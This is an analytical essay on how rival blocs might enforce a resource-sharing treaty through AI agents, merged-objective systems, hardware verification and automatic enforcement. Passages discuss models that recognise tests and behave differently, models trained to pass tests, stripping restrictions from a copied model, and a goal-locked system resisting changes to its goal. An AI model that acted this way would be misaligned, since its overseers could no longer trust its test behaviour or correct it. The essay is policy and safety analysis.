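Bloc A might ask its agents to design self-copying mining machines for use in A's half. The agents would have no grounds to refuse, because the treaty lets A use that half as it likes. A's human engineers could then reprogram a few of the machines and send them into B's half. A would have broken the treaty without any of its agents doing so.

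The agents could build into each machine a lock that stops it at the boundary. This would protect B only if A's engineers couldn't remove the lock from a machine in their own workshop. The agents could instead refuse to do any research that might help with a seizure. Patell and Guest warn that such broad limits might be hard to build and might sacrifice far too much, since they could also block beneficial research.

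How much of this loss A would accept depends on how it values resources. If its utility is logarithmic, it would prefer an even split to an even-odds gamble for dominance even if limits on research shrank the total from 10,000 units to just over 200. But if A values every unit equally and expects a contest for dominance to destroy 1 per cent of the total, it would reject any limits that shrank the total by more than about 1 per cent. A bloc that values every unit equally also has the most to gain from seizing B's half later.

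A less restrictive rule would have each agent estimate what its owner is likely to do with an invention, and refuse only when the danger to the deal is high. The agent would then have to predict the conduct of people who may not yet have decided to break the deal, or who may not yet be in power. It would also need a reason to consider how others might use its inventions, beyond whether it complies itself. A list of forbidden orders does not provide that reason, but an agent whose goal was the compromise itself would have a reason to protect the deal from its own inventions.

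## AI systems whose goal is the compromise itself

A treaty-following agent works for Bloc A and refuses only what the treaty forbids. The blocs could instead build a system that works for both and has the compromise as its goal. It would try to fill A's half of space with flourishing minds, keep B's half untouched and prevent suffering minds everywhere. Such a system has a merged objective, a single goal that combines the aims of several parties.

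The difference matters in cases like the mining machines, where people misuse an invention that no clause forbids. A system with a merged objective would count the loss of B's half as its own failure, whoever caused it, so it would have a reason to build in a lock, track the machines, or refuse the job.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, suggests that parties with different values could solve commitment problems by designing AI systems that represent all their interests and giving those systems enough military power to enforce the compromise. The systems would then hold the decisive advantage, so A would be too weak to break the deal. Their goal would also stay the same when A's leaders changed, which would remove the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe.

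But the blocs would first have to agree on what the system should maximise.

### Adding two utilities together

The simplest merged objective is a weighted sum, w × U(A) + (1 − w) × U(B). U(A) and U(B) measure how good an outcome is by each bloc's standards, and w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on A's standards. The system chooses the plan with the highest expected total.

*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) summarises the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 argument for this formula. If the parties agree on the probabilities, they and the system all maximise expected utility, and the system respects any preference the parties share, then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs.

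*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a short geometric proof of a closely related result. Each possible plan is a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. The system can also choose between plans at random, so the points fill a shape with no dents. A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan is better for one bloc without being worse for the other, and such plans lie on the shape's upper right edge. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives the weights.

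The proof leaves the choice of weights open. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) points out that a policy can be Pareto optimal even if it ignores one player completely, so even a weight of 1 on Bloc A can meet that standard. The blocs would also have to agree on a scale for utility, because utility has no natural unit. If A reported its utilities on a scale twice as large, it would double its influence without changing w.

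Suppose each unit of resources counts as one unit of utility for the bloc that receives it, however many units the bloc already has. With weights of 0.51 on A and 0.49 on B, each unit that the system moves from B to A adds 0.51 to the weighted total and subtracts 0.49, so the system gives A all 10,000 units. If the weights are swapped, it gives everything to B. With equal weights, every split has the same total, so the system has no reason to prefer an even split to one that leaves B with nothing.

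The problem disappears if both blocs have logarithmic utility. Each bloc's share then equals its weight, so a weight of 0.51 gives A 5,100 units. For the linear case, Critch suggests a similar fix, slightly adjusting the utility functions so that the edge of the shape curves. Equal weights would then give the even split, but slightly unequal weights could still give a very lopsided one.

A guaranteed share is more reliable. The blocs could tell the system to maximise the weighted sum only among plans that give each of them at least 4,000 units, or fix both shares at 5,000.

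They could also use a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, which picks the split that maximises the product of the two blocs' gains over having no deal. The product would be zero if either bloc gained nothing, so the rule gives both something whenever a deal can benefit both. The table shows the results when both blocs value every unit equally and a contest for dominance would destroy 1 per cent of the prize.

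| What the system maximises | Circumstances | A's units | B's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Weight of 0.51 on A | 10,000 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | Weight of 0.49 on A | 0 | 10,000 |
| Weighted sum, at least 4,000 units each | Weight of 0.51 on A | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Nash product | Even odds of winning the contest | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Nash product | A has a 90% chance of winning | 8,960 | 1,040 |

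In the last row, the fallback values, which are what each bloc could expect from a contest, are about 8,910 units for A and 990 for B. A deal saves the 100 units that the contest would destroy, and maximizing the Nash product divides them equally. The blocs would have to write the fallback values into the goal when they sign, because if the system recalculated them after A had pulled far ahead, A's would approach 10,000 units and B's share would shrink to almost nothing.

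Critch notes that each bloc also has an incentive to exaggerate its fallback. Under the Nash product, every 10 units that a bloc adds to its claimed fallback give it another 5. A fixed half share is much harder to manipulate.

The ban needs separate treatment, because a system that maximizes a weighted sum of the blocs' utilities would break it whenever the weighted gain to A exceeded the weighted loss to B. Suppose the weights are equal, and the existence of one suffering mind lowers B's utility by 100 units while the mind's labour raises A's by 150. Creating the mind raises the total, so the system would create it. The blocs should make the ban a rule that no gain can override.

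A merged objective does have one advantage over dividing territory, because it can allocate resources according to what each side values. Gilboa and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice values an apple as much as two bananas, and Bob values a banana as much as two apples, so both gain if Alice takes both apples and Bob takes both bananas. Similarly, bloc A may care most about stars that supply a lot of energy, while bloc B cares most about planets with life of their own. A system that understood both aims could give each bloc more than half of what it values.

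### When the blocs expect different things

Harsanyi's argument assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Critch and Russell found that fixed weights no longer work when people's probabilities differ.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Half a cake is worth 20 to either of them and a whole cake 30. Neither cares about the colour of the cake, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second plan, but no fixed pair of weights can produce it.

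Critch and Russell proved that this happens in general. If a plan is Pareto optimal at the start, judged by each party's own beliefs, the system must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what the system later observes. The calculation resembles updating beliefs on new evidence, except that it changes how much each party's aims count.

Suppose the blocs start with equal weights and disagree about whether an AI system will be able to run a whole economy by 2035. A gives this an 80 per cent chance and B gives it 20 per cent. If it happens, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If A again gave 80 per cent and B 20 per cent to the actual outcome of a second, unrelated forecast, the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06.

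With logarithmic utility, weights of 80 to 20 give A 8,000 units and B 2,000. Before the event, each bloc expects to be the one with 8,000 units and values the plan as much as a guaranteed payout of about 6,060. An even split would give each bloc 5,000, so both prefer the plan. If the blocs instead value every unit equally, they stake everything. The better forecaster then takes all 10,000 units, and each bloc calculates its own expected share as 8,000.

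In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small system of this kind and ran it on a simulated frozen lake. One party wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would work as intended. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery, so one move in five would go wrong. When the researchers made every move work, the system first headed for goal 2. It turned toward goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row, which had only about a 17 per cent chance under the second party's beliefs.

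The first move went wrong when the ice was slippery. The first party had thought this impossible, so its weight immediately fell to zero and could never recover. A bloc that is certain of something false could lose its whole share in the same way.

Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing party would judge its prospects at each step. In the run on firm ice, the second party's expectations stayed high until the system turned, then fell sharply. They warn that a party in this position may be tempted to stop cooperating. Critch and Russell likewise expect such contracts to help only if the parties keep to them after the bets are settled.

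This makes the original commitment problem worse. If Bloc A loses the bet and later finds a way to overpower the system, it would gain 8,000 units from a breach instead of 5,000.

### Whether a bet is still a compromise

The blocs wanted to insure each other against losing, but a bet on AI progress gives them a new way to lose. Forecasting well is also no evidence that a bloc is right about morality. Critch observes that the system behaves as if it were discovering which party's aims are correct, and that people often regard this mixing of "is" and "ought" as an error.

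The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin would not count the blocs' agreement to the bet in its favour. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to sweep away a backward way of life, and the others because they are sure it will not. Mongin argues that a unanimous preference carries no moral weight when it rests on contradictory reasons.

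For such cases, Gilboa and colleagues propose counting a change as an improvement for everyone only if there is some single belief under which all the parties would still want it. With logarithmic utility, A prefers the 80-to-20 plan to an even split only if the chance of the event is above about 66 per cent, and B prefers it only if the chance is below about 34 per cent. No single belief satisfies both, so the plan fails this test. The original deal passes, because both blocs prefer an even split to a contest if they agree that the odds are even.

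Critch would reply that the blocs give up something by refusing the bet, and that less attractive terms make them more likely to build rival systems. This matters little if their utility is logarithmic, because they already have ample reason to sign. It matters more if they value every unit equally, but then the bet would leave one of them with nothing, which the compromise was supposed to prevent.

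Secrets are another reason to leave the bet out. The theorem assumes that each bloc knows what the other believes and has already decided not to change its mind. In practice, A knows more than B about progress in A's own laboratories, so it could hide a breakthrough, bet on it and take part of B's share.

The blocs could rule out bets by fixing their shares and giving the system a single set of forecasts, but the system would then sometimes reject a plan that both of them want. Mongin describes a theorem about people who differ in both beliefs and aims. If a system acting for them has one consistent set of beliefs and aims, it cannot respect every preference they share unless it copies its beliefs or its aims from one of them. If the rejected plans are mostly bets, giving them up is reasonable in exchange for a secure half.

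### How a goal could last for millions of years

The blocs need their deal to last far longer than most constitutions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it feasible to preserve a complicated goal, and institutions that pursue it, for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They don't claim that people will choose to do so.

They first argue that people could store a whole AI system and consult it later. A written text can't answer questions its writers never considered, but an AI system can learn what the parties meant and discuss hard cases with them while they are alive. B's negotiators could, for example, explain to it whether a happy mind that sometimes grieves counts as a suffering mind.

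Digital storage can also correct its own errors. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of damage between checks, keeping three copies and going by the majority reduces the chance of an error to about 0.03 per cent, and more copies reduce it much further. Copies on different continents, and eventually around different stars, would protect the goal from earthquakes and meteorites. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

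A working system has to learn about the world, and its goal may change as it learns, even if the original system is stored perfectly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest often resetting most systems to a state that others have tested thoroughly. For an important decision, the institution could start up the original system, whose goal has had no chance to change, and tell it only what it needs to know.

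It could also activate many copies, brief each one differently and take a majority vote. If each copy independently has a 10 per cent chance of judging wrongly, a majority of 25 copies will be wrong about once in six million votes. But if all the copies share a flaw, or the same bad argument persuades them all, 25 copies are no safer than one.

The proposal works only if people can align AI, which means making systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this for advanced AI, but they think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. In their view, systems of roughly human ability would be enough, and an institution with no rivals could use slow and expensive methods to check them.

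The institution must also be dominant, with uncontested military and economic power. Finnveden and colleagues imagine that a large majority of the world's powers set it up and give it the means to defend itself. It would have to stop anyone from building a rival force or leaving for unclaimed parts of space without permission. The blocs would need to prevent unauthorised departures anyway, because an unauthorised expedition is the most likely way for someone to take B's half.

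Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a version without a single dominant institution. Two countries could keep their own armed forces but agree that every military and police AI on both sides will enforce the treaty. If one country then outgrew the other, its whole army would still enforce the treaty.

Either version has to be in place before anyone wins, because a victorious A would have no reason to hand over power. The blocs would therefore have to give up control while they were still evenly matched.

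### Drift and unforeseen cases

Most goals depend on concepts that may change as a system learns. For example, if scientists found that minds come in degrees, the system would have to decide what the ban now covered.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a system may have drifted if it plainly contradicts the original goal, reaches conclusions that a less informed copy rejects after hearing a fair summary, or makes judgments that depend on the order in which it heard the arguments. These checks are sensible, but they cannot always separate drift from learning. A copy from the year of the signing might reject a conclusion only because it had missed a thousand years of research on minds. If the blocs always sided with the earlier copy, the system would never learn anything that its makers found shocking.

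When copies cannot agree, a cautious institution could pick an option that is less than ideal but definitely not catastrophic. It could also avoid the question, or even halt progress in philosophy and technology so that fewer new questions arise. This caution would often favour Bloc B, because the safest choice will often be to do nothing, and Bloc B wants a galaxy where nobody does anything. Bloc A should insist that doubts about its own half be resolved in favour of settlement, except where the doubt concerns the ban.

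Resets and tests also raise a moral problem. Finnveden and colleagues note that some of these methods would be seriously unethical if people applied them to human minds, and that AI systems may matter morally too. This is especially awkward for these blocs, because an institution that repeatedly woke copies, put them through simulated crises and erased them might be creating the suffering minds it was supposed to prevent.

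### Successors that drop the terms

The system will eventually have to build a replacement, and the terms of the compromise could be lost each time this happens. If each new generation has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the terms, they have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 generations. At 99.9 per cent, that rises to about 90 per cent. Storing the original goal perfectly doesn't help if the system in charge no longer consults it.

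A merged objective is useful here because it would give the system a reason to have its replacement protect the deal, even if no clause required it. Forethought adds that people could reload the original system to check whether later ones still have the same goal, and compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

The original may be less capable than the successor it has to check. A clever successor could behave well in every test and badly only in situations the testers cannot create. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each generation only slightly more capable than its testers, using several testers for each new system, and inspecting its internal workings as well as its behaviour. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eventually build highly transparent systems if it were willing to pay for them.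 Their argument is about what should be possible, and no experiment over many generations supports it yet.

The institution could avoid the problem by never improving its AI. It would then have to stop everyone else, including both blocs, from building anything better. That would protect the terms but give up discoveries that might have made each half of space far more valuable.

### The cost of a system that nobody can correct

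A system that nobody can turn against the deal can't be corrected if the deal turns out to be a mistake. The blocs might define a flourishing mind by its behaviour and later learn that the minds in A's half feel nothing. Their definition of suffering might miss a kind of misery that nobody had yet recognised. The system could understand these mistakes and still carry out the deal, because that is the goal it was given. It might even resist attempts to change its goal, since a system with a different goal would do less to achieve the present one.

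The deal may also harm people who had no part in it, as the American bargain over slavery did. If the states had entrusted that bargain to such a system, neither the Civil War nor a constitutional amendment could have ended slavery.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. But they think some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from taking over later. They favour institutions that resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The blocs could allow amendments only if both agree, and keep the old terms in force until then.

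A could attack such a procedure by creating minds that call themselves members of Bloc B and vote to give B's half away. Forethought expects that people will be able to choose the preferences of most new minds. The blocs would therefore have to decide in advance who may consent on B's behalf.

They would also have to watch for false agreement when choosing the voting rule. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which supporters and opponents of an amendment both welcome a two-thirds rule because each side believes that more than two thirds of voters are on its side. Blocs A and B might likewise agree on a voting rule because A expects future minds to share its views, while B expects them to grow fond of untouched space.

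Suppose B would lose its whole half either if A captured the amendment procedure or if a mistake went uncorrected. B should then accept the procedure if it is more likely to correct such a mistake than to be captured by A. Both probabilities are hard to estimate, which is a reason to begin with modest protection. Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could at first aim to stay stable for a few decades, then for centuries as people become more confident about what they want to preserve. This would give the blocs time to find mistakes, provided the system kept its power during each review.

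B would also need to verify the system's goal before the blocs switched it on. Forethought thinks two countries could in principle check each other's military and police AI if researchers learn to read a system's goals from its weights.

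## Verification and automatic enforcement

Whether the blocs rely on treaty-following agents or on a system with a merged objective, Bloc B must be able to check the two claims Patell and Guest identified: that Bloc A's known AI systems match A's description of them, and that A has no powerful systems hidden elsewhere.

The checks must withstand a determined effort to defeat them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade verification. Bloc A would have reason to spend far more, since a successful breach is worth 5,000 units to it.

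### Inspecting AI without learning its secrets

B's inspectors would ideally examine everything to confirm that A's systems are as described. But A has good reason not to let them read its models' weights or watch its researchers at work. An inspector who can read a model's weights can also copy the model, and one who watches the researchers may learn how to build a better one.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but allowed the similar SS-25, which carried one. Inspectors told the two apart with a detector that measured neutrons from outside the canister, so they never had to see the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites this detector as an example of good verification and notes that AI has no equivalent, because no physical measurement shows what harm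 an AI system will do.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe what could take its place. Most of the work, in their view, is establishing which models, data and code a data centre really used. Inspectors can then run agreed tests on them, for instance on a small group of computers that both sides guard, and take away only the results. The plan has six layers, each of which could provide separate evidence:

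| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep records of what they run | B may not trust the supplier, and A may have to replace older chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware beside each chip |
| Sensors | Meters record power use, and trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work | A could design code and data to fool the reruns |
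| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | B spies on A | Outsiders cannot easily confirm what B finds |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that states could get around the chips, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people are closer to ready, but they will weaken as AI takes over the work, because a laboratory with twenty loyal employees and a million AI agents has few potential whistleblowers.

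Even if a perfect inspection showed B exactly which model controls A's fleet, B might still not know whether that model would obey an order to cross the boundary.

### Models that suspect a test

One way to test the model is to put it in a simulated crisis and order it to seize B's half. But recent models often identify such exercises as possible tests, and sometimes write this in their reasoning. As Kolt warned, agents often behave differently when they recognise a test.

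Good behaviour is weaker evidence when A's model suspects a test, because B cannot know whether the model would have behaved as well without the suspicion. Suppose B runs 1,000 simulations, and A's model refuses all orders to seize anything but voices suspicion in 960 of them. If the model obeyed 7 per cent of such orders when it suspected nothing, it would still have about a one in twenty chance of refusing in all of the other 40. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 40 without saying so.

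Bloc A could make matters worse by deliberately training a model to behave well in tests. B most needs to know how the model would act after A has won, but that situation is the hardest to simulate because the model would have to believe the victory was real. A model might refuse every simulated order to break the compromise and still obey a real one after A wins.

A model that can never rule out that it is being tested might also behave well in a real crisis, which could reassure B somewhat. But A would control what the model sees, and could show it overwhelming evidence that the order was real.

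Inspectors could instead try to infer the model's intentions from its internal workings. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says these methods cannot yet provide conclusive evidence that all experts would accept. B would therefore be risking half of space on a disputed interpretation.

### Chips with built-in guarantees

Some researchers want to move part of the inspection into the hardware. Their proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), would place each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. This processor can sign statements about what the AI chip has done and block work that breaks agreed rules. If anyone tampers with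 the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys, so it can no longer sign statements that B would accept. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

Bloc B would worry that A had built a backdoor into the device. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that rivals could design the device together and make each other justify every choice. The rivals could also use two guarantee processors, one from each side, and lock the device whenever the outputs differ. Or each side could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which gives it good reason to make them strong. This exchange would not work for the guarantee processor, because a hidden flaw there might let B restrict A's chips in ways A never agreed to.

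Inspectors would have to watch the factories too. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand. If A slipped 1,000 corrupted devices into production, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. With 100 corrupted devices, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, and with a single device to 0.1 per cent. These low odds are a problem because one corrupted device may be enough to smuggle a powerful model out of the controlled system.

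FlexHEGs are still at an early stage. In February 2026 Patell and Guest cited an estimate that the technology might need several more years of development. The blocs could start with existing security chips, but Aarne and Petrie expect most commercial designs to be too weak for a contest between states.

### Attacks by whoever holds the hardware

Recent attacks on existing security chips support that doubt. Many server processors offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that keeps data encrypted even from the computer's operator. A TEE can also produce a signed statement of which program it has loaded. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one such system, warns that the statement proves which code is present but not that the code is correct. *PAL*M* (2026) extends the idea to statements about the properties of AI models but assumes nobody physically attacks the hardware.

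In 2025 researchers published two practical attacks of this physical kind, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the attacker inserts a small device between a computer's memory and its slot, and can then extract secrets from repeated patterns, because current TEEs encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time.

SecurityWeek reports that the TEE.fail device can be built from ordinary parts for under $1,000. An attacker can also use it to steal keys that undermine Nvidia's protection for AI work, and then run that work unprotected. According to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), the company plans no fix because it does not claim that its product resists physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position.

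That is fairly reasonable for ordinary customers. *TEE Anchor* notes that an attacker has to reach the machine, so computers in a well-guarded data centre are safer. But Bloc A, the party B is worried about, guards its own data centres, so B would need its own people or cameras beside the machines.

A FlexHEG enclosure would contain the memory as well as the chip, so an attacker would have to break it open before inserting anything. That should stop a cheap attack, but nobody knows whether it would stop a state with years to practise.

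The lock would hold only while A needed the locked chips, so it would matter less once A had won. A could then expel B's inspectors and take its time opening the enclosures. The devices might erase their keys and destroy their chips, which would alert B to the breach, but A could build new chips without enclosures.

### Looking for hidden data centres

B must also confirm that A has no undeclared systems. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the control of AI hardware into three tasks: watching known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power.

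New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. The Dutch firm ASML builds all the most advanced lithography machines, three firms make the necessary memory, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden stocks only once, when the agreement began.

That search is hard because small data centres look like ordinary buildings. The table measures their size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

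| Size | Power | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite an automated satellite search that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. This is only one study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But these figures don't account for owners trying to hide their sites. If they do, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

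Sales records help limit how many advanced AI chips could be unaccounted for. Researchers traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in one worldwide count to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

Even 10,000 H100s, running for 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That would break two of four proposed treaties that ban training above a fixed limit, since one sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Bloc A might need even less computing, because it could copy a declared model and retrain it to remove its restrictions, which takes far less than training a new one.

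### Programs that can read each other

If these difficulties disappeared and each bloc could read the other's intentions perfectly, the blocs could make an unusual kind of promise. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considers games in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other's source code.

Suppose each bloc chooses once, at the same moment, whether to keep to its half or try to take everything. If both try to take everything, they fight, each with an even chance of winning, and destroy a tenth of the prize.

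| | B keeps | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 5,000 each | A gets 1, B gets 10,000 |
| **A grabs** | A gets 10,000, B gets 1 | 4,500 each on average |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A and B each do better by grabbing, whatever the other does. So both grab and average 4,500 units, although both would prefer 5,000.

Each bloc can now submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, keep. Otherwise, grab." If both submit it, the texts match and each bloc gets 5,000 units. If A switches to any other program, B's program grabs, and A gets 4,500 at most. Neither bloc can gain by switching, so they cooperate in a single round, without reputation at stake or later punishment.

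The result has limits even in theory. A program that always grabs is still the best reply to another that always grabs, so the blocs could end up fighting anyway. Comparing texts is also brittle, since one extra space would start a war. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld later proposed a more robust program. It has a small chance, say 1 per cent, of keeping to the deal without checking the other program. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. Two such programs always cooperate, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that keeps to the deal without checking. A program that always grabs would average only 4,555 units against Oesterheld's program.

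All of this assumes a neutral computer that runs exactly the programs the players submitted and carries out the programs' choices. Without one, Bloc A could show B a cooperative program and run a different one. The game also assumes that B's program can hurt A by grabbing. After A has won, B's program can no longer do that, so A would have no reason to cooperate. To bind A then, a program would have to control A's forces from a machine that A could neither stop nor alter.

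Today's AI systems are unlike these short programs, too. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues that advanced AI may be as opaque as a human brain, so two systems could inspect each other's code and still not know what the other will do. A party could also secretly arrange something in the outside world before letting others inspect its code.

The essay suggests that several parties could jointly build a far more capable AI to judge whether each of them means what it promises. This arbiter would not punish anyone. It might be very expensive to build, and even a large advantage in ability might not be enough, since people still struggle to predict the behavior of a worm with 302 neurons. One reader objected that scientists have the worm's wiring diagram but may lack the strengths of its connections, whereas an arbiter would have an AI system's weights. This difference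 makes the idea more promising, though it is still unproven.

### What the DAO theft showed about automatic rules

The reader who raised the point about the worm also suggested that a party could use a blockchain to commit to a particular AI system. A blockchain is a shared record that many independent computers maintain, so no single owner can change it. Some blockchains also run programs that move money automatically when certain conditions hold. Such a blockchain looks like the neutral machine the blocs need.

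The idea was tested in 2016 on the blockchain Ethereum, where investors put about $150 million worth of its currency, ether, into an automated investment fund called The DAO. The fund's terms gave its code priority over any description of it in ordinary language. The code paid out withdrawals before updating the balance, so the same money could be withdrawn repeatedly. On 17 June an attacker used this flaw to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, into an offshoot of the fund.

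The code delayed any further withdrawal for several weeks, and Ethereum's users spent that time arguing about whether to reverse the transfer. Some thought a reversal would defeat the purpose of automatic rules, while others wanted to return the money. On 20 July most of those who ran the network switched to new software that moved the ether to where investors could reclaim it. A minority kept running the old version under the name Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

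No single person could have reversed the transfer, but the people who ran the computers could reverse it by agreement. If Bloc A came to own most of the computers that enforced the deal, it could change the rules in the same way. B could keep the original version running on its own machines, as the minority did, but records showing that B owned half of space would have no effect on A's fleet.

The reversal can also be seen more sympathetically, since the DAO's code contained a mistake and most users were glad to be able to correct it. The blocs' code will probably contain mistakes too, so the blocs may not want a machine that nobody can overrule.

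### Escrow and chips kept abroad

Enforcement requires punishing breaches as well as finding them. Aarne and Petrie assume that other states would retaliate against cheats, but they may be unable to do so once A has won. The blocs might therefore want A to set up penalties in advance.

In escrow, an outsider holds something valuable and returns it only if its owner keeps a promise. This stops working once the deposit is returned. If party A gets its deposit back in year ten, it can seize party B's half in year eleven. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that A could use without taking it back. A would house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If A moved against B, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

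A could add chips to the deposit as its economy grew, which would help make the forfeit large enough. But it could also build a second set of chips at home and then sacrifice the ones abroad.

A might try to recover the deposit by force. The host could destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack on B, so A would have to attack the host and B at once. That is harder than attacking B alone, but a party with a decisive advantage could probably manage it. It could also threaten the host into ignoring the breach.

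### Weapons that can only defend

A different approach is to limit what A's weapons can do. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", an idea from the engineer K. Eric Drexler. These weapons would arm themselves only when their sensors detected an attack by someone else, so A could not use them to strike first.

The trigger is easy to abuse. A could stage an attack on itself and feed the evidence to its own weapons. B could hide a real attack so that A's defences stayed locked. Each bloc would also have a motive to propose trigger conditions that it secretly knew how to fake.

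A simpler lock would disable a weapon that entered a forbidden area. The lock would only have to determine the weapon's location, which is much easier than working out who started a war. This would suit the blocs well because their deal draws a boundary. Far from Earth, a spacecraft could determine its position from the stars, which A cannot change, although A could still tamper with the sensors.

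Several nuclear powers have long fitted their warheads with locks that prevent anyone from using the weapons without a code. These locks restrain a rogue officer but not the government that holds the codes.

B would therefore have to check that A could not remove the locks and was not building unlocked replacements. The locked weapons would also have to make up most of A's arsenal. Even then, A could occupy B's half with mining machines not classed as weapons.

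### Automatic loss of one's own assets

Bloc A could also install a device that damages A itself after a breach, so no outsider would need the courage to punish A. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts power to important military data centres when it detects a first strike. Forethought suggests putting AI systems in charge of such devices and letting each side inspect the other's.

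The closest precedent is the "snapback" clause in the UN resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party to the agreement formally complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not stop their return. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. The clause had restored the sanctions automatically in law, but governments still had to enforce them.

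A physical switch would avoid that weakness but make mistakes more damaging. If it checked for a breach once a day, with a one in a million chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm over a thousand years would be about 31 per cent. B might also fake a breach to cripple A. The blocs could let someone cancel the penalty, but A would then put pressure on that person. They could limit the damage by locking A's assets for a fixed period instead of destroying them, though a shorter lock is a weaker deterrent.

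A's simplest escape is to build new data centres without the switch. Patell and Guest suggest that the device could treat this as a breach too and shut down the existing ones. The device would first have to detect the new sites, which brings back the problem of hidden data centres.

### Automatic retaliation

Bloc B could install its own device to strike A after a breach. Human leaders might decide that revenge was pointless once they had lost, and A might count on that. Forethought describes AI systems that would retaliate anyway, and compares them to "Dead Hand", a Soviet system for launching nuclear weapons even if an attack had killed the leadership. AI could respond in a more measured way, answering a small breach with a small penalty.

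The Soviet system illustrates two ways automatic enforcement can fail. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that the Soviet Union barely mentioned the system to outsiders, and a device cannot deter A if A has never heard of it. Automatic systems may also respond to things their designers did not foresee. In September 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false, but a fully automatic system would have had no officer to make that judgment.

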